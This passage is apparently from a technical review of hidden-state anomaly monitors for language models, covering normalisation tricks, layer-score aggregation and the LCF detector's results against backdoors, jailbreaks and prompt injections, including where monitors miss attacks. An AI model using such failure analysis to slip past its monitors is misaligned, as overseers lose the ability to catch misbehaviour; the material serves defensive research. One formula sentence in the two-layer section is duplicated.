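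Pooling does harm even when the error rate is the same everywhere. Let $b_i$ be the share of bad cases that come from topic $i$, $n_j$ the share of normal cases that come from topic $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the probability that a bad case from topic $i$ scores higher than a normal case from topic $j$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} b_i\, n_j\, A_{ij}.$$

With three equally common topics, only a third of the pairs compare cases from the same topic. If the topics' scores lie far apart, topic alone determines the order in all the other pairs, and the bad case scores higher in half of them. The pooled AUROC is then $(1+\bar{A})/3$, where $\bar{A}$ is the average AUROC within topics. Even a score that separated the cases perfectly within every topic would reach only 0.67.

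This simple formula comes close to what Yeats and colleagues measured on their most severe factual errors.

| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | Pooled, measured | Pooled, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The attention score did worse on the pooled topics than on any single topic. The match with the formula is partly luck, because the formula assumes equal shares of the three topics and each topic's AUROC comes from that topic's own best layer. But the match shows that differences between topics are large enough to account for the whole drop.

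Subtracting a topic average works only if the monitor can classify each input by topic and has normal examples of each topic. Most of the corrections below are designed to remove unwanted variation without a list of topics.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

A statistic that sums contributions from every token grows with the length of the text. The hidden and attention scores therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens $m$, which takes almost no computation and needs no reference data. But division removes only the part of the length effect that is proportional to $m$.

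The attention score shows what can remain. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, so that token $j$ gives itself a weight of $1/j$. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{1}{j} = -\frac{\log m!}{m} \approx 1 - \log m.$$

The exact values are −1.51 for 10 tokens, −3.64 for 100 and −5.91 for 1,000, even though the model distributes its attention by the same rule in all three texts. Matrix entropy has a similar problem because its maximum is $\log m$. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found in *Self-Attention as Transport* that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of attention-based spectral scores by up to 0.28.

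*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, correlated strongly with answer length on question-answering data, at 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 on Mistral 7B. The hidden score correlated much less with length, at −0.19 and 0.31, but it was barely better than chance at detecting false answers, with average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54. EigenScore and the hidden score are different statistics, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. In a separate comparison, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama and 0.69 on Mistral, where EigenScore also had 0.69. These results suggest that some of the apparent accuracy of hidden-state scores comes from length.

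Test labels can also favour long or short answers. Many researchers have labelled answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE cut-off for a correct answer, whether or not they were true. A score that tracks length then appears more accurate than it is because it predicts these labelling errors. On one set of trivia questions, the hidden-state score's AUROC for Mistral was 0.84 with ROUGE labels and 0.61 when a language model judged the answers.

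A score that doesn't depend on scale can still depend on length. *D-Score* (2026) counts how many singular values of the hidden-state matrix (the square roots of the Gram matrix's nonzero eigenvalues) exceed a relative threshold. Multiplying all activations by the same factor leaves the count unchanged. But the matrix for a text of $m$ tokens has at most $m$ nonzero singular values, so the maximum count is lower for short texts than for long ones.

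### Scaling each dimension by its own spread

Some coordinates of a hidden state vary far more than others. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 on normal inputs and another has 0.5. An input that shifts the first by 10 and the second by 2 adds 100 and 4 to the squared Euclidean distance. The first shift therefore counts 25 times as much, although it is only 0.2 standard deviations and the second is 4. The diagonal Mahalanobis distance divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which changes the contributions to 0.04 and 16. This requires a stored mean and standard deviation for each coordinate and a reference set large enough to estimate them. With 200 examples, the standard error of $\sigma_j$ is about 5% if the coordinate is roughly Gaussian. A bigger risk is a coordinate that is nearly constant in the reference data but occasionally jumps on harmless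 inputs. Its estimated $\sigma_j$ is too small, so a single jump can dominate the score.

Mixing topics in the reference set causes the opposite error. A coordinate's total variance is its variance within topics plus its variance between them. In the invented example, the good answers have a pooled standard deviation of about 7.7, so the gap of 1 between good and bad answers shrinks to 0.13 standard deviations. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation gives every coordinate the same overall weight but leaves the topics just as far apart relative to the signal. The reference data must therefore resemble the monitored traffic, which is one reason LCF needed separate reference sets for emails and coding questions.

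Scaling changes nothing in a full Mahalanobis distance. If $S$ is a diagonal matrix that rescales the coordinates, the covariance becomes $S\Sigma S$, and

$$(Sx - S\mu)^\top (S\Sigma S)^{-1}(Sx - S\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Standardising each coordinate matters little to a trained classifier, which can adjust its weights to each coordinate's scale. *LLM Microscope* (2025) compared classifiers trained on hidden states with and without standardisation and found almost identical performance. Standardisation helps an unsupervised score that would otherwise weight coordinates by their raw size.

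### Giving every activation the same norm

The norm of an activation is its length as a vector, $\|x\|_2$, which has nothing to do with the number of tokens. It can vary a great deal among normal inputs, and a Mahalanobis distance then partly measures the norm. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found this in image classifiers. In a model called SwinV2-B, images with a large norm received high anomaly scores and images with a small norm received low ones, whether or not they belonged to the normal data. Their remedy is to divide each activation by its norm,

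$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|_2},$$

both when they estimate the mean and covariance and when they score a new input. Unlike the scaling of coordinates, this is not a linear map, so it does change a full Mahalanobis distance.

Dividing each vector by its norm can help when normal vectors differ mainly in length. Suppose they all point in nearly the same direction but have norms between 5 and 15, with a mean of 10. A normal vector with a norm of 15 is then a Euclidean distance of about 5 from the mean. A foreign vector with a norm of 10 that points 20 degrees away is only $2 \times 10 \times \sin 10^\circ \approx 3.5$ from the mean, so the normal vector seems more anomalous. After division by the norm, the normal vector's distance is close to 0 and the foreign vector's is about 0.35.

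Müller and Hein tested 44 image classifiers on five sets of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of normal images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. The correction reduced the average share from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a set screened to exclude normal images, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The ordinary distance had also missed many images of noise or a single colour, whose activations tend to have small norms. On SwinV2, it failed 10 of 17 tests with such images, and the corrected version failed none.

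The correction made detection worse on three of the 44 models. In two of these, the norms already varied about as much as a Gaussian model predicts, so there was little to correct. The method's drawback is that it maps $x$ and $2x$ to the same point. In the earlier example, where the foreign group had the same mean as the normal data and 10% less variance in every coordinate, only the norm distinguished the groups, so normalising would reduce almost perfect separation to an AUROC of 0.5. All of these tests used image classifiers, so before discarding the norm, an operator of a language model would need to check at each layer whether it tracks the score on normal inputs and whether known failures change it.

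### Subtracting a background distance

Another correction aims at dimensions that carry no useful signal. As the earlier calculation with 4,096 coordinates showed, ordinary variation in thousands of dimensions can drown a clear shift in one. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract that variation by measuring distance twice. They divide the normal data into classes, fit a mean $\mu_k$ to each class and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and fit a second, background Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ to all the data together. If $D_k^2$ and $D_0^2$ are the squared distances to class $k$ and to the background, the relative Mahalanobis score is

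$$s(x) = \min_k \left[ D_k^2(x) - D_0^2(x) \right].$$

In a dimension where all classes have the same distribution, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. For example, suppose normal data form two classes with means of −10 and 10 in the first coordinate. Each class has a variance of 1 there, so the background variance is 101. The other 4,095 coordinates are noise with variance 1. A foreign input at 0 in the first coordinate is 10 standard deviations from both classes, which adds 100 to its squared distance. But the noise gives the squared distance a standard deviation of about 90, so the ordinary distance has an AUROC of only about 0.78. The subtraction removes this noise, so the foreign input scores 100 and normal inputs score near 0.

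Ren and colleagues observed the same pattern when distinguishing two similar collections of photographs. Only the 120 dimensions with the largest variance separated the collections, and the remaining dimensions obscured the difference. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. With BERT, an early language model, it raised the AUROC for recognising requests outside a set of known intents from 0.75 to 0.92.

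Most of the relative distance's benefit disappeared after Ren and colleagues trained the models further on the normal classes. On the same intent task, the ordinary distance then scored 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They conjecture that this training leaves few uninformative dimensions to subtract. A test on DNA sequences was the exception, where the relative distance raised the score from 0.56 to 0.72 even after the extra training.

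Two later results weaken the case for the relative distance. In Müller and Hein's experiments, it wrongly accepted 41.8% of unfamiliar images without normalised norms, barely fewer than the ordinary distance. With normalised norms it accepted 38.9%, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary distance with the same correction. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance on their models with Alice-like and Bob-like names. Like Mallen and colleagues before them, they found that it performed poorly compared with the ordinary distance, and they dropped it after preliminary experiments. Johnston and colleagues give no figures, so their result is weaker evidence.

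The method also needs the classes to differ meaningfully from the background. If the normal data form a single class, the two Gaussians are identical and every input scores 0. A language-model monitor usually has no class labels, so its developer would have to cluster the reference data or fit the background to a broader collection of text. If the background is too broad, subtracting the distance to it can lower the scores of inputs that are far from both the reference data and the background, including some that the monitor should flag.

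### Comparing a response with altered copies of itself

Yeats and colleagues remove topic differences by giving each response its own reference group. Their procedure, perturbation normalisation, first locates the answer inside the response. It then makes $k$ copies of the response with different answers, runs them through the model, and computes the same statistic $f$ for each. If $f_0$ is the value for the original at a given layer, and the values for the copies at that layer have mean $\bar{f}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, the new score is

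$$f^* = \frac{f_0 - \bar{f}}{\sigma_f}.$$

Each numerical question had six altered copies, with −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 added to the answer. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, while a wrong answer should not stand out in this way.

Take the correct response that $46 \times 53$ is 2438, and suppose its hidden score is 4.9. If the six copies score 5.2, 5.4, 5.1, 5.3, 5.5 and 5.3 (again invented numbers), their mean is 5.3, their standard deviation is 0.129, and

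$$f^* = \frac{4.9-5.3}{0.129} \approx -3.1.$$

A topic that raised all seven scores by 4 would leave $f^*$ unchanged. So would one that doubled them.

With all three topics pooled, normalisation raised the AUROC on the mildest factual errors from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. Removing topic differences cannot explain all of this, because the hidden score's AUROC on these errors within single topics averaged only 0.68 before normalisation (0.88 for multiplication, 0.66 for history and 0.51 for counting). The copies must also have removed differences between questions within a topic, such as the wording and the size of the numbers.

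Several features of the test make 0.96 an optimistic figure for a deployed monitor. Yeats and colleagues used labelled errors to choose the layers, 30 for the hidden score and matrix entropy and 31 for the attention score. They tested only one model, on responses they had written from a template. They also created the errors and the altered copies in the same way, by adding an integer to the answer. If an answer is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, one of the six copies restores the correct answer, which may help to separate the wrong response from its neighbours. None of the copies would do so for a larger error.

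The answer was easy to find because the template fixed its position. For ordinary responses, Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could find it, but this would take more computation and add another source of error. Processing the six copies also takes extra computation, though a system can reuse the hidden states of all tokens before the answer because later tokens do not affect them. The method cannot screen a prompt before generation because it needs a response that already contains an answer.

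Choosing the alterations would be harder outside arithmetic. If a false statement names Sydney as Australia's capital, its altered copies could name Melbourne, Perth or a vegetable. If the copies are less plausible than the false answer, the false answer may score below all of them and look correct. A jailbreak or a backdoor may have no single answer to alter.

### Checking whether length still drives the score

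LCF uses only the last token of the prompt, so a longer prompt does not raise the score simply by adding more tokens to a sum. But that token's hidden state can still depend on its position and on how much text comes before it. The injected prompts in the LCF tests are always longer than the clean ones, so a rise in score might reflect the presence of added text more than the instructions in it.

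*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* checks whether added length drives the score, using a method other developers can copy. Each of 100 pairs contains a clean prompt and a version with a harmless but unrequested instruction. The check correlates the change in length $\Delta L$ with the change in score $\Delta D$ across these pairs. If added length drove the score, longer insertions should raise it more, and the correlation should be positive. It was negative for all four models in both the email and the coding setting, from −0.17 to −0.67. With 100 pairs the standard error is about 0.1, so the value nearest zero is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but none of the eight correlations is evidence of a positive one.

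The LCF paper also reports Cohen's $d$, the average change in score divided by its standard deviation, after controlling for length. The values range from 3.5 to 8.6. The paper describes them as three to seven times the uncontrolled effect in one place and three to five times in another, but the published values give ratios of about 1.5 to 5.2. The controlled values also seem to depend on an extrapolation. Removing a linear effect of length multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.985 for Llama 3 on emails ($r = -0.17$). That would raise $d$ only from 2.33 to 2.37, yet the paper reports 3.51. The average change must also have increased, presumably because the calculation estimates the effect of an insertion of zero length, which no pair in the data contains.

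The negative correlations are the stronger evidence, but they only compare longer insertions with shorter ones, which may also differ in what they ask for. A score that jumped whenever someone appended any text, however short, could still pass this check. Adding ordinary text of the same length as the insertions to the clean prompts would test for that directly.

Without matched pairs, a developer can measure the correlation between score and length while controlling for correctness. Wrong answers are often longer, so even a score that responds only to errors will correlate with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of correctness from both score and length. For a confidence score computed at the first token of Llama's answers, the correlation with length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one dataset of factual questions, but only from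 −0.23 to −0.18 on another, where length still had some influence.

Measuring the AUROC separately for short and long texts shows whether a detector works at every length. The trained hidden-state detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in four groups of increasing length. Among the longest tenth of outputs, its AUROC fell to 0.865, with an uncertainty of 0.08 because that group had only 31 cases. The effect of length can differ between models, so the check needs repeating for each one. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the attention score's performance rose from 0.50 on the shortest fifth of responses to 0.77 on the longest for one model, but showed no such trend for another.

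If length does drive the score, the monitor can compare each input with normal inputs of similar length. Let $a(m)$ and $c(m)$ be the mean and standard deviation of normal scores at about $m$ tokens. The corrected score is

$$s' = \frac{s - a(m)}{c(m)}.$$

This correction needs no examples of failures, but it needs normal examples across the full range of lengths, and it becomes guesswork for texts longer than any in the reference data. It can also discard useful evidence. On the dataset that showed the uneven attention scores, the share of hallucinated responses from the first model rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length was a good predictor there, so removing its effect would lower the pooled AUROC. A monitor that needs this information can use the token count as a separate input, so that the contribution of the hidden states can be tested separately.

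## Combining scores from many layers

Scoring every layer of a 32-layer model produces 32 anomaly scores for each token, but a monitor compares a single number with its cut-off. The layer that best separates bad inputs from normal ones changes with the model and the kind of misbehaviour, so watching one fixed layer, though simplest, won't always work best.

### Where the signal sits

The backdoor tests in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* show how much the best layer for detection varies. They cover 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four models, two planted behaviours (an insult and a refusal to answer) and seven types of trigger. For each backdoored model, the tests measured how well each layer alone separates triggered inputs from clean ones. The table divides each model's layers into three equal bands and gives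 the average AUROC in each band, along with the number of backdoors, out of 14 per model, whose best single layer was in that band.

| Model | Early AUROC | Middle AUROC | Late AUROC | Best layer: early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

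A fixed late layer would suit Gemma 2 but not Llama 3, where the best layer ranged from 3 to 29. Even for the same trigger, the opening words "Discussing OpenAI", Llama 3's best layer was 28 when the words set off the insult and 3 when they set off a refusal. The choice of best layer is noisy when several layers do almost equally well, so the band averages are stronger evidence.

The LCF paper also links depth to the type of threat. It reports that jailbreaks show most in layers 0 to 5, prompt injections in layers 9 to 25, and backdoors in the later part of the network. In the paper's own measurements, this pattern is at best a tendency. A harmless instruction inserted into a coding question disturbed late layers most on three of the four models, and backdoors on Llama 3 peaked most often in the middle layers. Either way, there is reason to monitor every layer when the type of threat can't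 be known in advance.

### How LCF computes its score

LCF reads the hidden states $h_l$ at the last token of the prompt and fits all its statistics to 200 clean examples. It starts with the difference between adjacent layers,

$$\delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l,$$

which is what one layer's attention and its small network added to the vector. A hidden state carries forward everything that earlier layers added, so a disturbance at layer 5 would still be present in the hidden states of every later layer. The difference isolates each layer's own contribution. On Llama 3, the paper compared 16 candidate signals, including cosine similarity and attention entropy, and these differences separated triggered from clean inputs best, with an average Cohen's $d$ of 2.20.

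LCF then measures how unusual each difference is with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which gives one distance $s_l$ per layer, and standardises the result, because these distances differ in scale from layer to layer. If $\bar{s}_l$ and $\hat{\sigma}_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's distances on the clean examples, then

$$z_l = \frac{s_l - \bar{s}_l}{\hat{\sigma}_l}.$$

A layer whose distances average 64 with a standard deviation of 4 turns a distance of 72 into $z_l = 2$.

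The values $z_1, \dots, z_L$ form the input's profile $z$. LCF estimates the covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$ of clean profiles and computes a second Mahalanobis distance, this time across layers:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar{z})^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (z - \bar{z})}.$$

LCF can use a full covariance matrix here because the matrix is small. With 28 to 48 layers, it has between 406 and 1,176 distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for the coordinates of a single hidden state. The model already computes the hidden states when it reads the prompt, and the paper measured a slowdown of no more than 0.1%.

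### Why 200 examples are not enough without shrinkage

Inverting a covariance matrix magnifies the errors in it. Suppose the layer scores were really independent with variance 1, so that every eigenvalue of the true covariance was 1. With $n$ examples and $p$ layers, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance $S$ would still spread over roughly

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{to} \quad \left(1 + \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

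When the true eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are all 1, the eigenvalues estimated from 200 examples range from 0.36 to 1.96 with 32 layers and from 0.26 to 2.22 with 48. The squared distance divides by these estimates, so in the worst direction an ordinary deviation counts 2.8 times as much as it should with 32 layers and 3.8 times with 48. The worst direction depends on which examples happen to be in the sample.

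Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, proposed an estimator that can be inverted without amplifying such errors. Software libraries such as skfolio, which is written for investment portfolios, compute it as

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, m\, I, \qquad m = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{p}.$$

Since $m$ is the average eigenvalue of $S$, this pulls large eigenvalues down and pushes small ones up. The best mixing weight is

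$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|S - \Sigma\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|S - mI\|^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared entries of a matrix. It is the share of the apparent structure in $S$ that comes from sampling error, and the method estimates it from the same data.

Even a small shrinkage weight $\alpha$ can matter. For 32 Gaussian layer scores with pairwise correlations of 0.9, $\alpha$ is only about 1% with 200 examples. Most of the true eigenvalues are 0.1, and the smallest sample eigenvalue is about 0.037. Shrinkage raises it to 0.048, which cuts the corresponding direction's contribution to the squared distance by nearly a quarter.

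### A two-layer example

For two standardised layers with correlation $\rho$, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$D^2 = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{2(1+\rho)} + \frac{(z_1 - z_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

For two standardized layer scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ with correlation $\rho$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is $D^2 = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{2(1+\rho)} + \frac{(z_1-z_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}$. The first term measures how far the layers have moved together, and the second measures how far they disagree. With $\rho = 0.9$, the profile $(2, 2)$ gives $D^2 = 16/3.8 = 4.21$ and the profile $(1, -1)$ gives $D^2 = 4/0.2 = 20$. Shrinking the correlation matrix by 20% towards the identity lowers the correlation to 0.72.

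| Profile | $D$ without shrinkage | $D$ with 20% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 2)$ | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 4.47 | 2.67 |

The smaller deviation, $(1, -1)$, scores higher because it breaks the two layers' normal pattern of rising and falling together. Shrinkage keeps the order but greatly narrows the gap, since it gives less weight to the estimated correlation.

This fits poorly with the paper's rationale that the combined distance detects a signal spread over correlated layers even when no single layer stands out. If the two layers were independent, $(2, 2)$ would score 2.83, but with a correlation of 0.9 it scores 2.05, barely more than the 2 from either layer alone, because the second layer mostly repeats the first.

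The distance also ignores sign, so $(-2, -2)$ scores the same as $(2, 2)$. A negative $z_l$ means that the input lies closer to the layer's centre than normal inputs usually do. LCF therefore flags inputs that are unusually close to the centre as well as those that are far away, and could catch a foreign group that varies less than the normal data. It also occasionally flags a harmless input that is very typical.

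### Maximum, mean and rank average

Simpler combinations don't use the covariance. The maximum keeps the highest $z_l$, and the mean averages them all. Rank averaging first replaces each layer's score with the share of normal examples that score lower at that layer, then averages these shares. Ranks prevent differences in scale and extreme values from distorting the result, but they also cap how much one layer can contribute. With Gaussian scores, the profile $(8, 0, 0, 0)$ has a higher mean than $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ (2 versus 1.5) but a lower average rank (0.63 versus 0.93).

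The best way to combine scores depends on the shape of the deviation. The next table gives approximate AUROCs for 32 Gaussian layer scores with a pairwise correlation of 0.9 and an exactly known covariance.

| Combination | Every layer shifts by 2 | One layer shifts by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Rank average | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Maximum | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 | 0.99 |

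The layer scores in a normal profile often rise and fall together, so the Mahalanobis distance discounts a shift shared by all layers, which a plain average would keep. The distance is better at detecting a shift in a single layer, which the average dilutes with the scores of the other 31. This advantage depends on the correlation between layers. If the layers were independent, the distance's AUROC for a shift in one layer would be only about 0.63.

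*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) also reports tests on German texts in which no combination method was best on every dataset. With one of the paper's layer scores, averaging across layers gave AUROCs of 0.97, 1.00, 0.76 and 0.99 on four datasets, compared with 0.93, 0.99, 0.61 and 0.97 for the last layer alone. The gain was largest on the third dataset, where the last layer did worst. With another layer score, the median did better than the mean on one dataset (0.97 against 0.93) and worse on another (0.77 against 0.85).

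### LCF's detection results

The next table gives LCF's results by threat. LCF's target false-alarm rate is 10%, but it flagged 12–22% of normal inputs on average in the backdoor and jailbreak tests and in each injection test, so the detection rates in the table come with many false alarms.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeed | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
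| Jailbreaks caught: role-play template | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks caught: softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks caught: computer-optimised gibberish | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Injected instructions caught | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code caught in emails | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code caught in coding questions | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

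Without a monitor, more than 97% of the backdoor attacks succeeded on average. The perfect results for injected instructions are less impressive than they look because, in the examples that the LCF paper prints, a bracketed label such as "assistant instruction" introduces the injected text and makes it stand out from an email or a piece of code. The same anomaly score is nearly useless for predicting wrong answers.

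The backdoor figures in the table include the Llama 3 model that already misbehaved on clean inputs and a similar model based on Qwen 2.5 14B, on which LCF missed 77.5% of the triggered inputs. The paper's headline averages exclude both models, which lowers the Qwen 2.5 14B average from 6.8% to 1.3%. The way LCF combines layers probably didn't cause these misses, because the best single layer had an AUROC of only 0.67 on either model.

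To find out what the combination contributes, the paper repeated the backdoor tests with only the third layer from the end.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, one layer | Attacks that succeed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.2% | 6.8% |

Combining layers helped most on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the single-layer score missed 70% of one attack and the combined score missed none of it. The two scores performed similarly on the other models, and the combined score flagged more normal inputs on all four, by up to 5 percentage points. Combining layers mainly protects against picking the wrong one. A score that draws on every layer is also harder to evade than one from a fixed layer. The comparison does not show whether the covariance matrix improves on a plain average, since neither score uses the matrix.

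Combining layers sometimes loses a signal that one layer has. On Llama 3, the combined score let through 30% of one refusal attack and 12% of another, while the single layer let through 0.5% and 1%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 45 alone separated one attack with an AUROC of 0.989 and missed 2% of it, but the combined score missed 10%. This can happen because a large shift in one layer may be small compared with the normal variation summed over all layers. If 48 layers were independent, the squared distance of a normal profile would average 48 with a standard deviation of 9.8, and a shift of 3 standard deviations in one layer would add only 9. That layer alone would have an AUROC of 0.98, while the combined distance would have an AUROC of about 0.72.

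Training on labelled attacks helps catch some of the attacks that the distance misses. In the paper, a small neural network was trained on Llama 3's standardised layer scores and tested each time on a type of attack left out of its training. On average, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.4% for LCF.

### Tests on models with two ways of answering

LCF's tests mostly involve inputs that look odd, such as trigger words and injected text. The models that answer correctly for one set of names and unreliably for another provide a harder test, because the two kinds of prompt differ only in the name. The research group EleutherAI fitted its detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the names the models answer correctly for, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using twelve new names of each type.

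The group mainly tried two kinds of detector input, hidden states and attribution patching estimates. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how far the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one attention head produced its average output instead. The group scored these inputs with the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and an isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. Performance can depend heavily on the layer. For modular addition on Mistral 7B, the isolation forest had an average AUROC of 0.74 across layers but 0.997 at layer 13.

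Combining the layers removed much of this dependence, at least where the anomalies were detectable. The table compares the average AUROC of a single layer with that of the combined score, using the Mahalanobis distance on hidden states. The Mistral figures come from EleutherAI's first account of the work and the Llama figures from Johnston and colleagues.

| Task | Mistral 7B, single layer | Mistral 7B, combined | Llama 3.1 8B, single layer | Llama 3.1 8B, combined |
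|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

For city populations on Mistral, combining the layers gave a perfect detector, even though a typical layer detected anomalies only weakly. But combining can also strengthen a reversed ranking. In a sentiment test on Llama, a detector based on attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 31, but it averaged 0.44 over all layers and fell to 0.32 when they were combined. Most layers ranked the cases slightly in reverse, and combining them averaged out the noise that had partly hidden this.

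The method of combination also matters when combining different kinds of evidence. On the sentence-implication task with Mistral, attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.91 and hidden states had 0.57. Averaging the two scores also gave 0.91. Concatenating the two sets of values before computing a distance gave 0.47, probably because the thousands of hidden-state coordinates outweighed the far fewer attribution values. On the hemisphere task, concatenating did better than averaging, with 0.997 against 0.85. Over all tasks, neither method beat hidden states alone.

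### Scoring whole batches

The largest gain came from giving detectors the unlabelled test inputs as a batch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a short summary of the work, reports that this worked better than scoring inputs one at a time. On Mistral, the best average AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.94. For Mistral's sentiment task, Johnston and colleagues report that no detector scoring single inputs exceeded 0.76 once its layers were combined, while the best batch method reached 0.975.

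That method, quantum entropy, rescales the hidden states so that the reference data vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight in the distance to directions in which the test batch varies more than the reference data do. Without this weighting, a clear shift along one direction would barely change a total distance over thousands of them. The method needs no labels because it finds these directions from the batch itself. Batch access alone was not enough, since two other batch methods averaged 0.78 and 0.83 on Mistral, no better than good detectors that score one input at a time.

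The benefit of batch scoring also depends on how common the bad cases are. If a share $q$ of the batch is shifted by 1.5 standard deviations along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to $1 + 2.25\,q(1-q)$. This is 1.56 when half the batch is shifted but only 1.02 when 1% is, a rise that sampling noise would easily hide. Unreliable answers were common in the test batches and all came from a single way of answering, so batch scoring would help much less on ordinary traffic. It also cannot stop the first bad case as it happens, so it is better suited to reviewing stored logs.

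### No detector works everywhere

On Llama 3.1 8B, every detector did poorly outside arithmetic. Some of these results are weak evidence against the detectors, because EleutherAI found in a follow-up that Llama had not properly learned the two ways of answering on the hemisphere task, the sentence-implication task and a set of science questions. But it had learned both for city populations and sentiment, where the detectors still averaged 0.49 and 0.53. A model can therefore behave differently in a way that matters without any of these methods scoring its hidden states as unusual.

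The follow-up traced much of the difference between the models to how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie at a given layer:

$$S_l = \frac{\|\mu_l^{\text{reliable}} - \mu_l^{\text{unreliable}}\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_l)},$$

where $\Sigma_l$ is the covariance of all test hidden states at that layer. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well with a separation below 0.01 and few that did badly above 0.1. The science questions were an exception, perhaps because almost all the easy ones had the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false". Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's, even though Llama answered more accurately on most tasks. An operator cannot compute $S_l$ in advance, because it requires labelled examples of the unreliable behaviour. EleutherAI has since given this line of work a lower priority.

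## Turning scores into probabilities and correcting their order

A reviewer can weigh a 20% chance of a jailbreak against the consequences of a false alarm, but cannot do the same with an anomaly score of 12. Converting the score into a probability also requires knowing how often bad inputs occur and what scores they receive. Methods that work without labels have to assume both. Labelled examples let developers measure both and, if used correctly, fix a ranking of inputs that was wrong.

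### Probabilities without labels

*Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (2024) lists two requirements for such a probability besides calibration. It should be sharp, meaning that values concentrate near 0 and 1, and refined, meaning that inputs with similar values have the same true label. A method that uses only the scores can be designed to produce sharp output, but it cannot measure refinement or calibration.

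The simplest approach is statistical scaling. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, fit a standard curve to the scores and measure how far into its upper tail each one lies. With a Gaussian curve, and with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the scores, this gives

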